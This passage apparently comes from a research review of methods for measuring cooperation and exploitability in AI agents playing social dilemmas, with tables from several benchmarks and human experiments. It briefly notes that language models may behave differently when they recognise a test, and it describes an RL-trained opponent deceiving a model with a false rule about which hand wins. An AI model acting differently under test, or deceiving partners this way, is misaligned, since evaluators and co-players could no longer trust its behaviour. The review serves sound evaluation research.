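All these measures describe what an agent does, but whether a move was a mistake usually depends on what the agent believed about its co-player, which the evaluator can't see. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed this uncertainty in *Facing the Grim Truth*. Their subjects played a robot, knew it used grim trigger, and saw its next move before choosing their own.

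The payoffs were T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15, which again put the threshold for cooperation at a continuation probability of 0.5. The best policy was therefore to cooperate in every round when the probability was above 0.5 and defect in every round when it was below. Each subject played 24 matches, four at each of six continuation probabilities, and knew the probability in each match.

The researchers ran the experiment with three groups: 100 students online in 2020, 149 workers from the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 101 students in a laboratory in 2025. The first two groups played mostly short matches and should have cooperated in 8 of the 24. The third group played longer matches and should have cooperated in 16.

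| | Online students | Online workers | Laboratory students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices per subject | 48 | 48 | 99 |
| Subjects who made every choice optimally | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Opened with cooperation at δ = 0.1 | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| Opened with cooperation at the highest δ (0.7 or 0.85) | 76% | 74% | 78% |
| Cooperated at least once after defecting | 52% | 54% | 60% |
| Defected at least once after a run of cooperation and never went back | 78% | 69% | 75% |

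Subjects responded gradually to the continuation probability instead of switching at 0.5. In the first two groups, more than half began by cooperating when the probability was 0.4, even though defecting was better.

The overall cooperation rate would have hidden most of this. The optimal policy in the first two groups required cooperation in 26 of 48 rounds, or 54 per cent. The students cooperated in about 50 per cent of rounds and the online workers in about 55 per cent, so both groups were close to the optimal rate. But only about 65 per cent of the students' choices and 60 per cent of the online workers' choices were optimal. Tossing a coin would have got half of them right.

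Cooperating after having defected is a clear error here, because the robot will never cooperate again in that match. The subject gets 15 points instead of 30, and the robot gets 120. This error is the closest thing to submission in the experiment. Against TFT, the same move could be a sensible attempt to restore cooperation, which is one reason Duffy and colleagues chose grim trigger. The error became less common with practice but didn't disappear. Some subjects may have been checking that the robot behaved as described, but that hardly explains why about a quarter of the online students made the error in three or more matches.

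The other common departure was to cooperate for several rounds and then defect for good. Duffy and colleagues call this end-timing and interpret it as a gamble that the current round will be the last. One laboratory student cooperated for five rounds and then defected in matches that had a 0.85 probability of continuing after each round. When one match ended after the sixth round, the student earned 45 points more than steady cooperation would have earned. When another lasted 15 rounds, the same plan earned 765 points, while steady cooperation would have earned 1,125. End-timing became more common with experience in the first two groups.

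This affects how an evaluator interprets unprovoked defection. Earlier researchers had treated defection right after mutual cooperation as a mistake in carrying out a strategy. In this experiment, much of it seems to have been deliberate, even though the chance of another round never changed.

The robot never defects first and never forgives, so the experiment can't measure how quickly people stop cooperating with an exploiter or how readily they restore cooperation. It also provides little evidence about concern for others, since the co-player was a machine. But an evaluator could easily extend the design by announcing a different strategy, calculating the best reply to it and scoring every choice the same way.

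### Cooperation compared with self-interest

If an agent cooperates with grim trigger because that earns the most points, is it being cooperative? *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (Barnett, Wantlin and Adams, 2026) defines cooperation by comparing what the agent brought about with what a self-interested actor would have brought about in a similar situation, given how the others behave and over a time span that the evaluator chooses.

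Barnett and colleagues find the self-interested course of action by turning the game into a Markov decision process, a standard model of a single decision-maker whose actions change the state of its surroundings. They treat the other players' behaviour as part of those surroundings and use an algorithm to calculate which actions would earn the most. They applied the measure to several social dilemmas and to predator–prey games.

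A simple version for the prisoner's dilemma, which is an illustration and not their formula, subtracts what the co-player would have earned with a self-interested partner from what it earned with the agent. Over ten rounds with no announced end:

| Co-player | Its points with a self-interested partner | Change with TFT | Change with ALLC | Change with ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 30 | 0 | 0 | −21 |
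| ALLC | 0 | +30 | +30 | 0 |
| ALLD | 10 | +4 | +40 | 0 |

The measure gives no credit for cooperating with TFT, because a selfish player would do the same. ALLD gets a negative score against TFT because it harms its partner more than a selfish player would. The measure gives credit for not exploiting ALLC, which a player's own payoff and both kinds of regret penalise.

But ALLC gets its highest score by giving 40 extra points to ALLD. If the evaluator adds up the columns, ALLC ranks as the most cooperative agent with 70, ahead of TFT with 34. A contrast with self-interest measures how much an agent gives away, so it can separate conditional cooperation from submission only if the evaluator reports it for each type of co-player.

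The time span also changes the results. If the self-interested actor looks only one round ahead, it defects against TFT too, so every cooperative move towards TFT counts as a gift of 3 points.

The self-interested actor in the table also knows its co-player's strategy, which a real agent may not. So the counterfactual comparison would credit an agent with generosity even if it cooperated with ALLC only because it feared its co-player might be playing grim trigger. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg argue in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* that judgments about whether one person helped another depend on both the difference the action made and what the person intended. The comparison covers only the difference the action made.

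### Testing the parts separately

Some researchers doubt that running more matches is the best way to learn about cooperation. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli proposes that evaluators of AI agents measure the capabilities and propensities that make up cooperative behaviour. A capability is something an agent can do, and a propensity is its tendency to do one thing over another.

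Tilli gives several reasons why play in familiar dilemmas is weak evidence of how agents would behave in real situations. Simple games may not resemble those situations, while complex ones make it hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Language models respond to irrelevant details of wording, have probably read about the prisoner's dilemma in training, and may behave differently when they recognise a test. She also worries that an agent may cooperate only because it isn't competent enough to pursue its own goals, which would give false reassurance. This last problem will weaken as agents become more strategic, but the others may not.

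She proposes instead that researchers find out how different properties of agents affect what happens between them, and that evaluators use many different tasks to measure how far a given agent has each property. Her list of 27 properties includes altruism, the ability to judge whether others are trustworthy, keeping commitments even when that is disadvantageous, and willingness to punish those who break norms. It also includes exploitability, which covers how easily others can exploit the agent and whether it protects itself or makes exploitation less rewarding.

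The distinction between capability and propensity helps diagnose submission. An agent that keeps cooperating with ALLD may not have noticed the pattern, or it may have noticed and cooperated anyway. An evaluator can check by asking it to predict the co-player's next move. If it correctly predicts defection and still cooperates, the problem isn't a failure to notice, and a better memory would not help. Better memory might help an agent that hadn't noticed the pattern.

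The grim trigger experiment supports measuring abilities separately. Subjects who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, where people do better if they question their first answer, were less likely to cooperate pointlessly after defecting and earned more points. Their scores had no detectable effect on how often they cooperated overall.

Separate measurements are harder to combine, though. Being slow to recognise exploitation or quick to forgive might do an agent little harm, but an agent with both traits could be exploited again and again. Exploitability is also difficult to measure without letting something try to exploit the agent, so at least this property still requires matches against defectors. Tilli also acknowledges that the results may depend on how researchers define the properties, and that researchers might overlook an important one.

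She therefore keeps simulated dilemmas as tests of predictions. If separate tests show that an agent recognises defection after one round and is willing to retaliate, it should have a stopping time of 1 or 2 against a co-player that turns to defection. If it keeps cooperating for eight rounds, either the separate tests failed to detect something or the list of properties is incomplete.

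## What do tests of AI agents compare against, and what have they found?

Most tests of AI agents score whole games, not the separate abilities that Tilli proposes to measure. Some compare an agent's score with what it would get if every player defected and if every player fully cooperated. Others count cooperative players, compare the same model under different prompts, or compare it with people. Only some include a co-player that tries to exploit the agent, so a high score can mean different things in different tests.

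### Scores between defection and full cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play four social dilemmas in every possible combination, and instructed each model to maximise its own points. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't.

One game was the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute to a shared pot. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the return. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it also takes $2 from the other.

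The models first played each game once. The researchers then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players:

- Repetition: after each round, the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8, and they see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players get new partners every round and see each partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners behaved.
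- Mediation: players can hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public.
- Contracts: players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

With mediation and contracts, the models themselves proposed the plans and voted on them.

The scores are scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. In all four games, the payoff from universal defection is also the security value, so a model that scores below 0 has earned less than it could have guaranteed itself. The table gives the averages over all four games. The second column shows the scores after better-scoring models had spread through the population.

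| Mechanism | Average with equal shares of each model | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, five of the six models almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, and scored −0.13. The others scored between 0.09 and 0.14. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector scores 2 on this scale whenever its partner cooperates. If one partner in six cooperates half the time, a model that always defects averages about 0.17. The positive scores are roughly what the other models would have gained by exploiting GPT-4o. The benchmark detected exploitation here only because the panel included an exploitable model.

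An agent can also average 1 without cooperating. Suppose half the panel is ALLC and half is ALLD. ALLD scores 2 against the cooperators and 0 against the defectors, so it averages 1, the score for full cooperation. ALLC scores 1 and −1, so it averages 0, the score for universal defection. To interpret a model's average, an evaluator has to look at the individual pairings, and Tewolde and colleagues ran each pairing only three times.

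The average over the whole population is easier to interpret. With these prisoner's dilemma payoffs, each cooperative move takes 1 point from the player and gives its partner 2, so the population's average score equals its cooperation rate. But this average doesn't show which models gave up points for the cooperation. With contracts, the Gemini version without reasoning averaged 1.14 and Claude averaged 0.56. A score above 1 could come from agreed transfers of points as well as from defection, but the researchers remark that Claude could be "overly nice" in this setting. Claude's score rose to 0.80 after selection, when the models that occasionally defected were rarer.

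The theory gives no reason to expect such large differences between mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller reputation system can all support full cooperation in equilibrium, although universal defection is also an equilibrium. In the tests, the simpler reputation system worked better than the fuller one, perhaps because the models handled the extra history badly.

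Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, compare agents with calculated reference policies instead. Their 20 simulated environments represent relationships, such as joint ventures, in which the players cooperate and compete at once. They report the percentage by which an agent's return is above or below the reference policy's.

Percentages of this kind depend on where the payoff scale starts. If an agent earns 30 points over ten rounds and the reference earns 10, the agent is 200 per cent ahead. Adding 1 point to every payoff changes nothing strategically, but the totals become 40 and 20, and the lead shrinks to 100 per cent. A scale with both ends fixed, like the one in CoopEval, doesn't have this problem. In some of their environments, Pant and Yu also use two references, with a free-riding equilibrium at the lower end and the best joint outcome at the upper end, so an evaluator can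 see where an agent falls between them.

### Which agents spread through a population?

The jump from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition comes from replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection. At each step, an agent's share of the population grows when the agent scores above average and shrinks when it scores below. Tewolde and colleagues ran 1,000 steps, starting from equal shares, to imitate users switching to better-performing models.

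The earlier ten-round totals show how selection can change a ranking. Suppose ALLC, TFT and ALLD start with equal shares of the population, and at each step every share is multiplied by that strategy's score divided by the population average. ALLD leads at first, with 24.7 points per match to TFT's 23. But ALLC players become rarer as ALLD exploits them, and after two steps TFT scores about as much as ALLD. ALLD then dies out because too few ALLC players remain for it to exploit.

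Similarly, in the public goods game with contracts, Qwen had the second-best score in a population with equal shares of all six models but the second-worst after selection. A model can get a high average in a mixed population by exploiting weak players, but it loses that advantage when those players disappear.

Selection doesn't remove all the weak players, though. In the example with three strategies, about one player in seven is still ALLC when ALLD disappears, because TFT always cooperates with it. Everyone then earns 30 points per match, or 1 on the CoopEval scale. The score of 0.99 under repetition could likewise come from models that retaliate, models that always cooperate, or a mixture. Any defectors had to come from the six models, so the simulation can't show how the final population would cope with a more determined exploiter. An evaluator could test this by adding ALLD at the end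 and checking whether it spreads.

The models' moves are some evidence that they weren't submissive. Under the reputation mechanisms, they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record at all, which a simple reciprocator wouldn't do.

Tewolde and colleagues also ranked the models by deviation ratings, a method related to chess's Elo ratings but designed for games in which both sides can gain. When the games were repeated, average ranks ranged from 2.8 for Gemini without reasoning to 4.8 for GPT-4o. The ranks of six models always average 3.5, so they don't show whether all six are easy to exploit.

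*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that put agents into mixed populations from the start. Entrants wrote code around a language model, and these agents talked and acted in simulated scenes such as haggling over a price or organising a strike. The other players followed prepared strategies, including naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. The organisers used new scenarios for the final evaluation, so entrants couldn't tailor their agents to particular partners.

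Each scenario ran in one of two modes. In resident mode, most of the players were copies of the agent being tested, and a minority followed a prepared strategy. In visitor mode, the agent was in the minority. The score was the share of all players whose strategies were jointly cooperative. The agents had moderate success in negotiation but did badly where they needed to persuade others or enforce norms.

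The evaluator counts players instead of adding up their points, so the score doesn't depend on the units of each player's payoff. But a count of cooperators doesn't show who benefited. If four residents cooperate and a fifth player exploits them, 80 per cent of the group is cooperating. Whether this earns a high score depends on what the scenario counts as joint cooperation.

The organisers also chose scenarios in which agents can reach their goals only by finding mutual gains. That suits their purpose but leaves out situations, such as a match against ALLD, where an agent should stop cooperating. Resident mode with an uncooperative minority comes closest to a test of exploitation. To measure exploitation with it, an evaluator would have to publish the minority's payoffs as well as the cooperation score.

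### Scripted co-players and the wording of the prompt

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs against co-players whose strategies are known exactly: TFT, a random player, ALLC and ALLD. Each model also played a copy of itself.

This panel favours defectors because only TFT reacts to what the agent does. The table shows the expected totals if the random player tosses a fair coin.

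| Agent | Against TFT | Against random | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 14 | 30 | 50 | 10 | 104 |
| TFT | 30 | 21.75 | 30 | 9 | 90.75 |
| ALLC | 30 | 15 | 30 | 0 | 75 |

Ranking models by their total points on this panel would reward constant defection. Ye and colleagues instead compared each model with itself under a different prompt, to find out how much a result depends on choices that researchers often regard as unimportant.

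They varied the format of the instruction to play strategically, the description of the game, and how the prompt presented earlier rounds. The table gives the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points, when two copies of a model played each other.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the instruction | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
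| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Presentation of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds when the instruction was in plain prose and in 23.0 per cent when it was a bulleted list. With 30 runs per condition, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was 62 to 88 points. Changing how earlier rounds were presented had a statistically significant effect only on GPT-5.2. Gemini's shift of 13.8 points was larger than GPT-5.2's but too variable to reach significance, so the result does not show that Gemini is unaffected.

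The bulleted list had a smaller effect against the scripted players than against copies. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate changed by an average of 27 points across the four scripted players, compared with 75 against its copy. This is probably because ALLC, ALLD and the random player ignore what the other player does, while a copy can answer one defection with another. Claude's and Gemini's rates also changed more against copies of themselves, by 46 and 29 points.

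DeepSeek's cooperation, by contrast, changed about 9 points less against a copy of itself than against the scripted players. In the earlier audit by Ye and colleagues, the same change of format shifted DeepSeek's cooperation with a copy by only about 1 point. An evaluator who tested DeepSeek only in self-play would therefore have missed most of its sensitivity to the prompt.

An average change over four scripted players doesn't show whether the model became more or less exploitable. A model that switches from constant cooperation to constant defection protects itself from ALLD, but it also exploits ALLC and loses the cooperation of TFT, so the evaluator needs a separate result for each scripted player.

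The earlier audit reports payoffs against ALLC separately. GPT-5.2 exploited ALLC in hardly any rounds when its instruction was written as prose and in nearly all when it was written as a table. GPT-5.2 earned 1.46 points more per round with the table than with the bulleted list, so it must have exploited ALLC in about a quarter of rounds with the list. How often it exploited ALLC therefore depended on the instruction's format, even though the meaning stayed the same.

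These audits show that one prompt isn't enough to test how well a model resists exploitation, though they don't measure that resistance in general. An evaluator could write several equivalent prompts before the test and report the worst result as well as the average. If a model passes the two-part test with one prompt format and fails with another, the evaluator can claim only that it passes with the first.

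### Audits that leave out the agent

The behavioural audit in Coopetition-Gym looks more like a direct test of exploitation. Players in the Gym's environments choose how much of an endowment to contribute, from none to all of it. Pant and Yu supply 126 policies to compare, including 16 learning algorithms, tit-for-tat, and 101 policies that always contribute a fixed percentage.

In the static part of the audit, all players start by contributing the same share. One player then halves its contribution while the others keep theirs. If that player gains and the others lose, the audit classifies the result as exploitative. The researchers repeat this with initial contributions of 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent.

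The researchers fix all the contributions during the audit rather than letting the algorithms choose them, so the result depends only on the rules of the environment and is the same for every algorithm. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equivalent audit would show only that defecting against a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating, whichever agents the evaluator meant to test.

The second part tests deviations over time. All the players start by contributing 50 per cent, and then one of them defects throughout, only early on, from some point until the end, or only in the last step, or reduces its contribution gradually. Sudden switches to defection were never exploitative in 504 tests. A gradual reduction over the last fifth of the match was exploitative in 6 of the 20 environments, where it raised the deviator's return by at most 0.41 per cent.

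Pant and Yu present the audit as a way to study trained policies, but they ran this part once for each environment and random seed, not for each algorithm. The environments contain rules for trust and reciprocity that penalise a player who stops cooperating. The 504 negative results therefore suggest that these rules make sudden defection unprofitable, but don't show that a trained agent would protect itself where no such rules exist.

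To test an agent, the evaluator has to let it respond to the deviation. Suppose a scripted player cooperates for five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and then defects for five:

| Partner | Scripted player's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates whatever happens | 40 | 15 |
| TFT | 24 | 19 |

The scripted player would earn 30 points by cooperating throughout. Switching to defection earns it more than that against the fixed cooperator but less against TFT. An audit that holds the partner's moves fixed shows a gain against both. The same script becomes a useful test of exploitation if the trained agent replaces the partner and chooses its own moves.

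### Opponents trained to exploit

Scripts test only the deviations an evaluator has thought of. In the item-division and coin games described earlier, Piche and colleagues also trained opponents to find weaknesses. They kept one agent fixed and trained a second against it using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward.

In the coin game, each player is dealt rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values the coins more. The players know only their own hands, so they have to tell each other what they hold. After about 50 training steps, an opponent had begun to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning effort. The opponent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore receive more of the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A similar experiment with GPT-5 nano, run only once,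 gave a similar result.

A fixed panel might not have included an opponent with this trick. However, failing to train a successful exploiter doesn't prove the agent is robust, because the training may have been too short or too simple.

The agents that Piche and colleagues trained to reciprocate did hold up. A new opponent that learned against them couldn't earn more by exploiting them and learned to cooperate instead. The researchers used a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes what an agent learns from each move. An advantage is the amount by which a move turned out better than expected. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages moves with a positive advantage for the agent itself. Leaving out the discounting of older rounds, Advantage Alignment uses

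own advantage + β × co-player's advantage × the agent's recent advantages,

where β sets the strength of the second part. Suppose a generous move has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its co-player, and β is 1. If the agent's recent advantages add up to 2, the total is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, so training makes generosity more likely in that situation. If they add up to −2, the total is −7, and training makes it less likely. The agent thus learns to be generous when play has been going well for it and to withhold generosity when it hasn't.

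Without the second part, every run ended in greedy play. Ordinary reinforcement learning also made several families of language model play greedily, even though some had cooperated more at first. In the coin game, these agents honestly told each other which hand they had but still claimed all the coins. Prompting an untrained model to play like TFT worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

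The table shows what a greedy player earned with different partners. In the item game, the greedy player was a program that claimed everything, and in the coin game, it was an agent that had learned to be greedy.

| Greedy player's partner | Item game | Coin game |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 141.7 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal agent | 86.5 | 30.0 |
| Another greedy player | 82.5 | 27.5 |

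Two reciprocal agents averaged 109.8 points each in the item game and 41.6 in the coin game, much more than a greedy player earned against a reciprocal agent. A player can guarantee itself an average of 82.5 points in the item game and 27.5 in the coin game by claiming everything; these averages are its security values. Against greedy players, the reciprocal agents scored 0.5 and 1.3 points below these values, so they would pass an exploiter test that allows a modest shortfall.

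These averages combine training runs with very different results. The researchers trained eight agents for each game and report that two of the eight runs converged to greedy play. If the two greedy runs in the coin game averaged 27.5, the other six would have to average about 46 to give the overall mean of 41.6. That split would also give a standard deviation close to the reported 8.5. In that case, the mean describes neither group, and anyone using one of these agents would need to test that agent rather than rely on the method's average.

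The researchers also paired learned agents only with agents from the run with the same number, so their results don't show whether reciprocal agents from different runs would cooperate with each other. The method may not transfer easily to other models. When the researchers applied the same settings to Olmo 3, another small language model, all three runs broke down and produced malformed output.

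### People as the standard

Some researchers compare AI agents with people rather than with a calculated payoff. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) had five small open-source models play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. They compared the results with those of an earlier experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, which had about 90 people in each condition. Players kept the same partner in one condition and changed partners between rounds in the other. For the models, the changing-partner condition paired a model that had a memory with an agent that had none, and the model with a memory was told that its opponent would change.

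| Player | Cooperation, same partner | Cooperation, changing partners | Points, same partner | Points, changing partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% | 212 | 157 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 300 | 300 |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% | 289 | 270 |
| Phi Mini | 28% | 50% | 177 | 248 |

People cooperated about half as much when their partners changed. Among the language models, Qwen's cooperation rate stayed the same, Phi cooperated more, and Falcon cooperated in more than 87 per cent of rounds in both conditions. These results are weak evidence about language models in general, because the models were small, the researchers report only one 100-round trial per model and condition, and they ran no statistical tests.

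The high scores don't show that the models played better than people. Qwen could earn 300 points only because its partner also cooperated in every round. If Qwen had instead joined the people who changed partners, and they had still cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time, it would have earned 3 × 28.5 = 85.5 points. That is little more than half of the people's average, and less than the 100 points it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. An agent that always defected in the same group would have earned 185.5 points.

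A model that cooperates more than people do may therefore be easier to exploit. People may cooperate less partly to protect themselves from partners who defect. If a model cooperates more because it misses or forgives defections, others can gain by defecting against it. But if the extra cooperation goes only to partners who return it, the model is no easier to exploit than a person. Distinguishing these cases requires separate cooperation rates for after a partner cooperates and after a partner defects.

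In a study that Tewolde and colleagues cite, Fontana and colleagues found that earlier language models were especially forgiving and slow to retaliate compared with people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This points to the more worrying explanation, at least for those models.

The human rate isn't a good target in itself either. It combines cautious players with trusting ones, and the same people would probably cooperate more in a group of reciprocators than in a group of defectors. Phi's rate with changing partners came close to the human rate for part of the match, but that doesn't show that Phi cooperated for the same reasons people did.

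Differences between experiments can also distort the comparison. In CoopEval, models cooperated less under reputation than under repetition. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, in which people tended to give more when reciprocity was indirect. But those people played a different trust game, in which receiving help encouraged them to help someone else, whereas in CoopEval a player's own record followed it to new partners. The different results may therefore be due to the experiments' designs as much as to the players.

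A fairer comparison would have people and models play with the same scripted co-players, with the same payoffs and the same information about when the match might end. If the models cooperate as much as people do with TFT but keep cooperating longer with ALLD, that is a weakness. To find out whether people would exploit it, the evaluator must also pair people with the models and vary whether they know their partner is a machine. That knowledge changed how people responded in the experiment with extortionate and generous programs.
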